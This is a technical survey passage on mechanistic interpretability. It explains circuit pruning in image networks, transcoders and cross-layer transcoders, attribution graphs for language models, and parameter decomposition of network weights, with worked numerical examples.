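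The result distinguishes two of the things people call entanglement. Terriers and cylinders share first-layer kernels because edges are useful for recognising both, just as cars and buses can share a wheel detector. They also share the neuron conv5:9, but for no apparent reason, since their computations are mostly separate between the first layer and that neuron. Pruning can separate the two circuits at conv5:9, but it keeps the shared edge detectors because both circuits need them.

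### A circle made of separate arcs

A single feature can have more than one circuit. Channel conv4:53 responds to concentric circles, which seems to be a single property. Hamblin and colleagues tested it on quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and orientations, and it responded to most of them. They then chose one arc that excited it strongly and pruned a circuit for that image alone.

The circuit pruned for an arc at one angle still responded to arcs of other sizes at that angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. A second circuit, pruned for an arc at a different angle, likewise responded to arcs of other sizes only at its own angle. The overlap between the two circuits was below 0.1, so the channel computes its response to a circle from parts that use almost entirely different kernels.

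It's more natural to describe this circle detector as one feature with several parts, each with its own computation, than to call it polysemantic, so low overlap alone doesn't prove that a channel has several meanings. Terriers and cylinders are a different case because we see no reason for anything to treat them as the same. To tell whether a channel has one meaning or several, we would need to know whether later layers use its value as a single fact or have to work out which of its causes was present. These circuits can't show that because they include only the layers before the channel.

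Pruning only for images that excite a feature can also miss the circuits that suppress it. In the same channel, right-angled corners produced negative values, even though their ends run in the same directions as an arc's. The channel apparently contains separate circuits that suppress corners, which would make it a detector of circles and not of squares. Pruning for an arc won't necessarily keep the kernels in those circuits, so a collection of circuits for every angle of arc would explain how the channel responds to circles but not how it rejects squares.

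The circuits for corners at different angles overlapped little, but a circuit pruned for one corner also worked for corners turned by 90 degrees. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that convolution explains this. Turning a corner by 90 degrees gives the same two lines with one shifted, and a convolutional layer detects a line wherever it is.

### Splitting a neuron into virtual ones

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, turned this kind of comparison into a routine procedure. They take the 100 images that excite a neuron most. For each image and each neuron i in the layer below, they compute

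A_i × ∂A/∂A_i

where A is the value of the neuron they want to split and A_i the value of the lower neuron. This is nearly the ActGrad product, with its sign kept. It gives one list of contributions per image, and a clustering algorithm sorts these lists into groups. Each group becomes a "virtual neuron", and a new image goes to the group whose average list is closest to its own.

In one of Dreyer and colleagues' image networks, this method split a neuron into one virtual neuron for lipstick and another for wild boar. To check more widely, they used CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, to measure how similar the images in each group looked. The groups were more uniform than those from an older method, which clusters images by the activation vector of the neuron's own layer.

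That older method goes wrong because an activation vector reflects everything in the image. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its top images also contain various aeroplanes and boats. These objects change the activation vectors but barely change the contributions to this neuron, since they have little effect on it.

PURE takes little compute because it uses only the previous layer and never removes anything. It therefore sorts images by how the neuron computes its response to them, without testing whether any circuit is sufficient. The researcher also sets the number of groups in advance (two in the main tests), regardless of how many meanings the neuron has. PURE would probably divide the circle detector's images by angle, and we would still have to decide whether these groups were different features.

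*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) starts from a single image and looks for several circuits at once. The method picks the neurons that respond to that image more strongly than to about 99% of other images, and traces each one forward through the network. It links a neuron to one in the next layer only if setting the earlier neuron to zero noticeably lowers the later one's activation and the two share many of the images that activate them most. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits, including one for flags, one for a clock and one for the sky behind.

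Both tests limit what such a circuit can show. Kwon and colleagues count only links that raise the later neuron's activation, so they would miss the circle detector's suppression of corners. They also require linked neurons to respond most strongly to similar images, which favours chains that follow one concept through the layers. If a wheel detector responds most strongly to bicycles, its link to a car detector would fail this second test, even though the network uses that link to detect cars.

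### Circuits for AlexNet's 1,000 categories

The last layer of an image classifier has one unit for each category. Andrade and Konkle (2025) extended the pruning method to all 1,000 of these units in AlexNet in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*. They scored each connection by activation times gradient and pruned the lowest-scoring connections first. They pruned the fully connected layers near the output before the convolutional layers.

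To decide when to stop pruning, they ran the full network but replaced the value of one category's unit with the value from its pruned circuit. The score was how often the network chose that category when it was correct, minus how often it chose that category when it was wrong. Since pruning can shift a unit's value up or down for every image, they also refitted one constant for each circuit. On new images, the circuits scored 47.5% on average, which is 90.9% of the unpruned network's 52.3%.

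They report an average sparsity of 45.3% but don't define the term. Their procedure moves through "increasing circuit sparsities" until accuracy falls too far, which suggests that sparsity means the share of connections removed. About 55% would then remain. If they follow the earlier pruning paper's convention, sparsity is the share kept, and about 45% remain. Either way, an average category needs about half the connections, far more than the 13 kernels of conv3:56.

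Some pairs of categories had quite separate circuits, but most pairs overlapped heavily. Some overlap is expected for circuits of this size, since two random halves of a network already have an overlap of about a third. We also can't infer the cause of the overlap from its amount. Two breeds of dog may share connections because both need a fur detector, while two unrelated categories may share them because some neurons are polysemantic.

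An earlier abstract on the same project, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025), reported very different results. A median of 5.0% of connections was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned score. Moderate pruning improved the score, which peaked at a median of 188% of the original with 13.3% of the connections left.

Neither abstract explains the change, but the later one describes several steps that the earlier one doesn't mention. The most important is probably the subtraction for false alarms. Suppose pruning removes mostly inhibitory connections and so adds 3 to the terrier unit's value for every image:

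| Image | Terrier unit, full network | Strongest rival | Terrier unit, pruned | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 8 | 9 | 11 | rival (wrong) | terrier (right) |
| Spaniel | 7 | 9 | 10 | rival (right) | terrier (wrong) |

If we test only on terriers, the circuit looks better than the network it came from. AlexNet gets about half its images right, so 188% of its score would mean recognising nearly every image of a category. A unit whose value is too high can do this easily. Counting false alarms on other images cancels the gain, and refitting the constant removes the upward shift in the unit's value.

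Other differences may have contributed. The later procedure prunes the fully connected layers until it reaches the permitted loss of accuracy, and only then prunes the convolutional ones, which could leave more connections than pruning all the layers together. Its results are also averages instead of medians, and its target score is slightly higher.

### What a score above the original means

Andrade and colleagues suggested that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that the peak at 188% occurs because pruning frees a category from this interference. This is compatible with the explanation above, since removing inhibition would raise the unit's value both for its own category and for others.

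If the full network misclassifies a terrier as a spaniel, a faithful account of its terrier unit should lead to the same error.

Pruned networks have scored above the original in other work too. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits behind 100 ImageNet categories in the image network ResNet-101. The full network recognised 78% of the images, and circuits made of the highest-scoring channels recognised 83%. Their own method raised this to 95% with about a third of the channels. The circuits recognised 94% of a collection of photographs chosen for being difficult, while the full network recognised 7%.

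Swapping a few of the example images can change a circuit. To address this, the researchers run the search 1,000 times, each time leaving out a random 60% or so of the images, and keep only the channels selected in more than 95% of the runs. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing any one image would not change the decision about any channel chosen or rejected this consistently.

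For the digital watch category, the channels that failed this test mostly responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues conclude that these channels were harmful because they tied the category to things that merely appear alongside it. That is plausible, but they measured accuracy only on images that contain the category. A circuit that labeled every photograph "digital watch" would score 100%. The guarantee doesn't help with this, because it concerns whether the method would select the same channels again, and a method can repeat the same mistake.

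In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) avoids the problem by fitting each circuit to the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and testing it on equal numbers of images from the category and from other categories. Zhang points out that fitting to the correct labels rewards a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes.

### Circuits in image transformers

Zhang's model is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Until recently, researchers studying circuits in such networks mostly selected neurons or features. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) instead select connections between attention heads and MLPs.

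One method for finding the connections behind a category such as zebras uses photographs of zebras and a second version of each in which software has painted over the animal with plausible background. The method goes through the connections one at a time and replaces the value each carries with its value for the zebra-free picture. If the score for "zebra" barely changes, the replacement stays. The connections that keep their original values have to carry whatever distinguishes the zebra from its surroundings.

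These circuits recognised their own categories almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the connections, though this accuracy was again measured only on images of the category itself. An older and faster method, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. The smaller circuits are still not easy to read, because each connection carries the entire output of an attention head or MLP, including all the features in that output.

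Related categories shared more connections than unrelated ones. The circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped more with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, which overlapped most with those for rifles. But when Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for the same category with other images, the overlap was only 0.6 to 0.8. They suggest that the model contains several partly redundant circuits for one category, and that researchers should think of a range of plausible circuits.

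CLIP-style models are easy to fool by writing the name of one object on a picture of another. Żukowska and colleagues used their circuits to reduce these errors. They located the connections that carry the written word and suppressed its effect there. For large text, the share of pictures that fooled the model fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect, so the ones they found contain something specific to reading the text, even if they leave other things out.

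Zhang worked with smaller parts: single neurons, single entries of the vectors that pass between layers, and the components of each attention head. The model has 74,160 of these parts. Zhang's circuits agreed with the model on whether an image belonged to the category in about 90% of cases, while random circuits of the same size did so in at most 68%. Once trimmed to a common standard of accuracy, Zhang's circuits contained 15% of the parts on average, or about 11,000 for one category, which is too many to draw.

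The category circuits overlapped far more than they would by chance. About 2.7% of all the parts belonged to at least 90% of these circuits, 14 times as many as for random circuits of the same sizes. These shared parts made up nearly a fifth of an average category circuit.

Zhang then tested whether each circuit contains the weights its category depends on. Zhang deleted 70% of the model's weights without retraining, which badly hurt performance on some categories, and then restored only the deleted weights that lay inside one category's circuit. This undid most of the damage to that category. Restoring the same number of weights from elsewhere helped far less, even when they came from other categories' circuits. So although the circuits share a core, each also contains weights that matter more to its own category than to others.

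Zhang's study mainly tested whether pruning a whole model makes its circuits simpler. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights and retrained the model to recover its accuracy. The category circuits then contained several times fewer weights, but only because the whole model had fewer. Counted by parts rather than weights, the circuits were slightly larger than before, by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points with the main pruning method, and they overlapped at least as much. Removing weights that the whole model can spare differs from removing those that one feature can spare, and it didn't separate the categories from each other.

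## Rewriting the network as connections between features

Zhang's circuits are too large to draw, and many of their parts have no clear meaning of their own. Another approach keeps the computation but describes it in more readable units. Researchers write each layer's output as a short list of active features, then work out how much each one contributes to the features in later layers. This produces a circuit diagram like the drawing of the car detector, but with lines between features instead of channels.

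### Two dictionaries with an MLP between them

Sparse autoencoders provide only part of what such a diagram needs. We could train one on the vector that enters a transformer's MLP and another on the vector that leaves it, which would give us features on both sides, but the MLP between them would still be a block of thousands of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To follow one feature through the MLP, we would have to follow all of those neurons.

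Even a single neuron causes trouble. Suppose p and q are input features, and the MLP computes the output feature

u = ReLU(p + q − 1)

When p is 0.5, raising it by 0.1 raises u by 0.1 if q is 1, but has no effect on u if q is 0. So no single number describes the connection from p to u. In a real MLP, the connection depends on which of thousands of neurons are on, and therefore on which other features are active.

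Replacing the MLP with a transcoder, which is wider and sparser, avoids this problem. Each of the transcoder's units, called features, has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The transcoder computes a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the encoder vector with the MLP's input and setting small values to zero. It then multiplies the decoder vector by that strength and adds the result to the predicted output.

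In the example, a transcoder could have one feature for "p and q together", with the strength ReLU(p + q − 1). The nonlinearity is still there, but it now belongs to a feature we can name, and what p and q contribute to that feature is a plain sum. If nothing nonlinear lies between an earlier transcoder feature s and a later one t, the contribution of s to t is

(strength of s) × (decoder vector of s · encoder vector of t)

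Only the first of the two factors depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

### A small attribution graph

In a transformer, attention and normalisation remain as nonlinear steps between features in different layers, because the attention patterns and the scale factor that normalises each layer's input depend on the text. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) run the model on one prompt, record the attention patterns and scale factors, and hold them fixed. The contributions between features are then linear for that prompt.

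The transcoder also misses part of each MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part back as a separate constant for each layer and token. With this correction, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt, even if the transcoder is inaccurate.

One of their prompts is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a small 18-layer research model completes with "basketball". A simplified graph for this prompt, with invented numbers, could have three features: "Michael Jordan" with strength 4, "say a sport" with strength 3, and "basketball".

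The first of these is active on the token "Jordan", so an attention head has to carry its contribution to the end of the prompt. Suppose that passing its decoder vector through the head and taking the dot product with the basketball feature's encoder vector gives 2. If the head's attention to "Jordan" is 0.5 and the normalisation divides by 2, the weight is 2 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.5. The contribution is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. Calculating the others in the same way gives the whole graph:

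| From | To | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| say a sport | basketball feature | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| error | basketball feature | | | 0.4 |
| basketball feature | score for "basketball" | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| say a sport | score for "basketball" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Michael Jordan | score for "basketball" | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
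| error | score for "basketball" | | | 1.0 |

The basketball feature's strength is the sum of its inputs, 2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3, and the output score is 8. The error nodes represent what the transcoder missed. Because they have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, we can see how much they add but can't trace where those contributions came from.

We can start the trace at a feature instead of at the model's output. If we start at the basketball feature, we can see how that feature was computed. It has a strength of 3, of which the Michael Jordan feature supplies 2, the sport feature supplies 0.6, and 0.4 is unexplained. This account covers one prompt only, and it explains the feature in terms of other features, which we can trace back in turn until we reach the tokens.

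Real graphs need pruning. About a hundred features are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs and convert the contributions to each node into shares that add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along every path to the output and add up the paths. In the example, the Michael Jordan feature has a direct share of 1/8, or 0.125. Its path through the basketball feature adds 4.5/8 × 2/3 = 0.375, so its influence is 0.5. The sport feature's influence is 0.3, and the two error nodes have 0.2 between them. If A is the table of all the shares, one formula gives every influence at once:

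A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning first keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then removes some of the connections between them. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections.

A contribution doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing its source. In the example, removing the Michael Jordan feature should lower the score by 1 directly and by 2 × 1.5 = 3 through the basketball feature, leaving 4. But transcoder features usually have a threshold. If the basketball feature needs an input of at least 1.5, the remaining input of 1 won't activate it, so its entire contribution of 4.5 disappears and the score falls to 2.5.

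### Basketball and addition

The real graph for the Michael Jordan prompt has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the scores of several sports. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features for basketball, which raise the score for "basketball" and lower the score for "football". Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing either group changed the output score a lot but changed the other group much less, as we would expect from two parallel paths.

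For addition, they traced how a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". One path estimates the rough size of the sum, and another computes its last digit. A feature on the second path is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it feeds features for sums that end in 5.

The arithmetic of these features explains why the model needs that intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately receives an amount that depends on the first plus an amount that depends on the second. Write F(a, b) for that total. Then

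F(1, 4) + F(2, 3) = F(1, 3) + F(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If the feature is computed in one step, each number adds a fixed amount to a total, and the feature is active when that total is above a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are made up of the same four amounts as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the two pairs of totals have the same sum. If both totals in the first pair are above the threshold, at least one in the second pair is too, and the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Computing the sum properly therefore takes two steps.

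When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was what you would get from 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, when by the same pattern 6 + 6 would have given 92, so the match with 9 + 9 may be a coincidence.

In these tests, setting a feature to zero often barely changes the output, so researchers have to push it to a negative multiple of its original strength. This suggests the features capture only part of the mechanism.

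### One feature in many layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same feature tends to recur across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each feeding the next. A likely reason is that the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer in many models. Each layer normalises its input, so anything written early becomes relatively weaker unless later layers keep adding to it.

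A cross-layer transcoder represents such a chain as one feature. The feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP and for every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer l is

ŷ_l = W_{1→l} a_1 + W_{2→l} a_2 + … + W_{l→l} a_l

where a_k lists the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and W_{k→l} contains their decoder vectors for layer l. All the layers train together, with one penalty on the squared errors and another on active features. The idea builds on *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note on sharing features between layers.

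The extra decoders require a lot of memory and computation. A model with 36 layers needs 36 decoder matrices for separate transcoders and 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 for a cross-layer one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the number of decoders grows quadratically with depth, but still considers them justified for systematic analysis.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on the 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. As a strict test, they replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with transcoder features and did not add the errors back. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls this setup a full replacement model. With the largest transcoder, it chose the same next token as the original model on half the test prompts. This figure understates overall agreement, because the test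 left out easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two scores that measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from an error node, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the tokens without passing through an error node.

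Ameisen and colleagues list scores beside example graphs for one prompt. Completeness is 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders, while the replacement scores differ much more, at 0.61 and 0.37.

Path length probably explains most of that difference. If every node gets 80% of its input from features, a path with one step keeps 80% of the influence, and a path with two keeps 64%. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Combining these lengths with the completeness scores gives

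0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40

which is close to the replacement scores. The lengths and the scores come from different prompts, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the cross-layer transcoder does better mainly because its paths are shorter.

Other groups have since trained their own versions. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library, reaches replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the models and prompts differ.

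### Shorter paths can skip real steps

Merging repeated features can also remove steps that the model actually takes. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen example, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph cannot represent that exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works this way, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

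*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows the problem in a toy network with a known circuit. The network computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

in two steps. Its first layer works out the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features recognised whole combinations of the four inputs and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The resulting diagram has one step where the network has two.

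The training penalty encourages a single feature to write to several layers. In Anthropic's version, the penalty on an active feature grows with its strength times the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, whereas two separate features, each writing to one layer, have a total of 2. For nine layers, the totals are 3 and 9. Once an early feature is active, having it also write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there, whether or not the model computes things that way.

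There is some evidence of the same bias in real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had roughly even numbers across layers. The two kinds of transcoder can also suggest different explanations of the same output. When Gemma-2-2B continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell", the per-layer graph contains general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also influence the model's output on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which suggests instead that the model recalls the memorised text. But nobody knows the true circuit here, so the per-layer graph could be the wrong one.

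The replacement score can't detect this problem. When a transcoder skips a step, the path gets shorter, and shorter paths raise the score.

Experiments on the original model are a better check. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in a graph and measured the change in later features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. But when attention is frozen, an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct connection, because the experiment repeats the calculation used to find that connection. Only indirect effects, where one feature changes a second, which changes a third, test anything about the model.

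The researchers also made the same small changes inside the model and the substitute model, and compared the effects. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In later layers they differed more, especially in size. The mismatch was about as bad with per-layer transcoders, which suggests that skipped steps don't cause most of it.

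*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that most features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B had no effect when removed alone. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy. If so, deleting features one at a time would miss ones that matter together, as with the two parts a and b that could each keep f at 1.

### What a graph for one prompt leaves out

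Frozen attention is the largest gap. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to that prediction. It doesn't show why the model attended to the earlier "Sally", which was presumably because that word followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active after "(B)" in the question. It doesn't show how the model identified B as the correct option.

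For their case studies, they chose behaviours where attention isn't the crucial step. But they also found many cases where this gap made the graphs essentially useless, and they suspect that attention is just as important for a wide variety of other prompts. An attention pattern could be traced too, but it depends on a product of two vectors, one from each token, so the contributions would belong to pairs of features. If a hundred features are active on each token, there are 10,000 pairs for every pair of tokens and every attention head. Draye and colleagues still list attention as a limitation.

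Inactive features are missing from the graphs too, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore leaves out the "can't answer" features, even though suppressing them is part of why the model answers. The researchers found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Pruning for one arc similarly missed the circuits that suppress corners.

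On unusual text, most of the nodes can be error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a request for malware, where the request was written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell where the refusal came from.

Some of a graph carries over to other prompts. The direct weight between two features, not counting attention, is the same for every input, so in principle we could draw one diagram for the whole model, but interference weights hide the useful connections. Restricting the diagram to one kind of task helps. Among the features active on two-digit addition, most of the connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59.

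Another option is to give more weight to connections between features that are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that this brought out more sensible connections, but it handles inhibition badly. If one feature always keeps another inactive, the two are never active together, so the method discards the connection between them.

### Features that split

A graph also depends on which features the transcoder learned. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A general feature for saying "during" would be active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some, and the features became more specific as the transcoders grew. This is known as feature splitting. A related problem is absorption, where specific features take over cases from a general one. A general feature for American cities might then respond to all of them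 except New York and Los Angeles.

Feature splitting makes it harder to say how a network computes a feature, since one feature in one dictionary may correspond to five in another. Smaller transcoders split features less, but they leave more of the computation to the error nodes.

For now, researchers group similar features by hand. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for forming the acronym DAG, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the three features as one. The grouping makes sense for this prompt, but it takes judgement and a lot of time, and another prompt might need a different grouping.

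A preliminary update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that the difficulty is more basic. A transcoder describes addition as a table of memorised cases, which is accurate in a sense but misses structure that would make the description much shorter. Such tables would probably need an astronomical number of features to capture everything a model computes. The update instead proposes replacing each MLP with a collection of linear maps, only a few of which are active at a time.

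### Sparse connections and uneven budgets

Training a transcoder to have few active features doesn't guarantee few connections between them. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also tries to make the connections sparse. It again uses two sparse autoencoders with an MLP between them, but trains the autoencoders together. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each output feature changes with each input feature. If k features are active on each side, at most k² entries are nonzero, which is 1,024 for k = 32. An extra penalty pushes as many of these entries as possible towards zero. This makes the connections sparser for each input, though they can still differ from one input to the next.

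*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, an early-stage project, applies the idea across layers by letting each feature depend on only a few earlier ones. Allowing more connections reduces the error, and the features and their connections often seem interpretable. To save memory, one version uses an ordinary cross-layer transcoder to determine which features should be active. This version can be used to explain how strong a feature is, but it can't replace the model by itself.

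Zhuo and colleagues studied how many active features each layer should get in Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 36 layers, when 360 are allowed per token. With ten in every layer, the transcoder left 5 to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Their method instead pools the candidates from all layers and keeps the 360 with the highest scores. A feature's score is its strength times the length of its joined decoder vectors.

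| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features in every layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| One pool for all layers | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Learned thresholds with a penalty | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

The pooled version gave most of the middle layers 12 to 14 features and the last layer fewer than one on average. It reconstructed the last nine layers slightly worse and all the others better. The overall error barely changed, but the replacement score rose by 0.04 on the 100 test prompts.

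All three versions have completeness of around 0.9 but leave over a quarter of the variance unexplained. The two measures differ because completeness measures only what influences the model's prediction. The budget is also slightly affected by the bias towards early layers. The third layer received 13.8 features although its error was low. Zhuo and colleagues suggest this is because early features can write to all the later layers with little extra penalty. They didn't test whether the pooled version skips steps more or less often than the others.

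### Cross-layer features for images

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) applied the method to CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer. Besides the image's patches, the transformer processes a classification token, whose final vector represents the whole image. They replaced the transformer's 12 MLPs with trained cross-layer transcoders and measured how well the network still classified images.

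Replacing all 12 MLPs for the classification token only hardly changed accuracy. On CIFAR-100, one version of the network scored between 61.3% and 61.7%, depending on the method used to enforce sparsity, essentially the same as before the replacement. Replacing the MLPs for the patches worked well in late layers, but in early layers the errors built up from one layer to the next.

The classification token starts out the same for every image, so everything it holds about a particular image comes from the patches, through attention. The substitute is least accurate in the early patch layers, which do the first work on the pixels, and this limits how far back towards the pixels the method can reach.

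The researchers can still write the final vector as a sum with one term for each layer's features:

ŷ_L = W_{0→L} z_0 + W_{1→L} z_1 + … + W_{L→L} z_L

Chatzoudis and colleagues explain the representation by using the terms to measure how much each layer matters and by finding images with similar features to illustrate what a layer contributes. Unlike the 13-kernel diagram of AlexNet's channel conv3:56, their method doesn't connect a particular feature to the pixels.

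## Splitting the weights into parts

A transcoder uses its own units to approximate a layer, so even an accurate attribution graph doesn't show how the network's actual weights produce the same result. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights themselves into parts that add up to the original, called parameter components. It tries to find parts such that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

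### More pieces than the rank

The simplest part of a weight matrix is a rank-one piece, which we get by multiplying a column of numbers u by a row of numbers v. The piece takes the dot product of its input with v and writes the result along u, so it has one read direction and one write direction. Every matrix is a sum of such pieces, and the sum can contain more pieces than the matrix's rank. For example, with a semicolon between rows:

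(2, 1; 1, 2) = (1, 0; 0, 0) + (0, 0; 0, 1) + (1, 1; 1, 1)

The matrix on the left has rank 2, so two pieces can also produce it:

(2, 1; 1, 2) = (1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5)

We can't tell from the matrix alone which sum better describes what the network does. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, gives the two-piece version and never produces more pieces than the matrix's rank.

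Splitting a matrix into as many pieces as its rank gives too few pieces when features are in superposition. In the pentagon network, the matrix that maps five features into two dimensions has one column per feature but a rank of only 2. If we split it into two pieces, most features need both. Splitting it into its columns instead gives each feature its own piece, and the pieces for inactive features output exactly zero.

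*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) shows that parameter decomposition finds these five pieces in a toy network of the same size that has an extra matrix in the middle. The extra matrix passes the two-dimensional vector on unchanged. In that matrix, the method finds only two pieces, both always active. All five features go through the matrix in the same way, so it contains no separate computations.

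### From toy networks to transformers

In the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), each component was a complete set of weights for the network. For each input, the method estimated every component's importance from gradients, kept a fixed number of the most important ones and trained them to reproduce the network's output.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with attribution-based parameter decomposition. Every component takes up as much memory as the original network. The researcher has to choose the number of active components in advance, and the method recovers the right mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings. It also relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed.

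The stochastic version splits each matrix into rank-one pieces, which take far less memory. It also trains small helper networks to predict how much of each piece we could remove on a given input without changing the output, and it tests the predictions by removing random amounts. The stochastic version recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks from the earlier work, and in two harder ones where the first method had failed.

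Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the stochastic version to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They trained a two-layer model to find the earlier occurrence of a special token and output the token that followed it. They found a single piece in each of the matrices that control where the model attends. They found 11 pieces in the second-layer matrix that carries the copied token, probably because one direction isn't enough to tell 128 possible tokens apart.

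Another decomposition, of GPT-2 small, used only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. It had 96 active pieces. A few pieces in the first MLP were active only on one athlete's name, and suppressing their directions made the model less likely to name that athlete's sport.

### Training against the worst removals

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues scaled the approach up to a complete small language model, using a version called adversarial parameter decomposition. They want components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible. On any input, as few components as possible should be necessary, and the unnecessary ones should be such that every combination of them can be removed.

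The method works with rank-one pieces of single matrices. Pieces that tend to be needed together can later form a larger component, but Bushnaq and colleagues found most pieces interpretable on their own and rarely grouped them.

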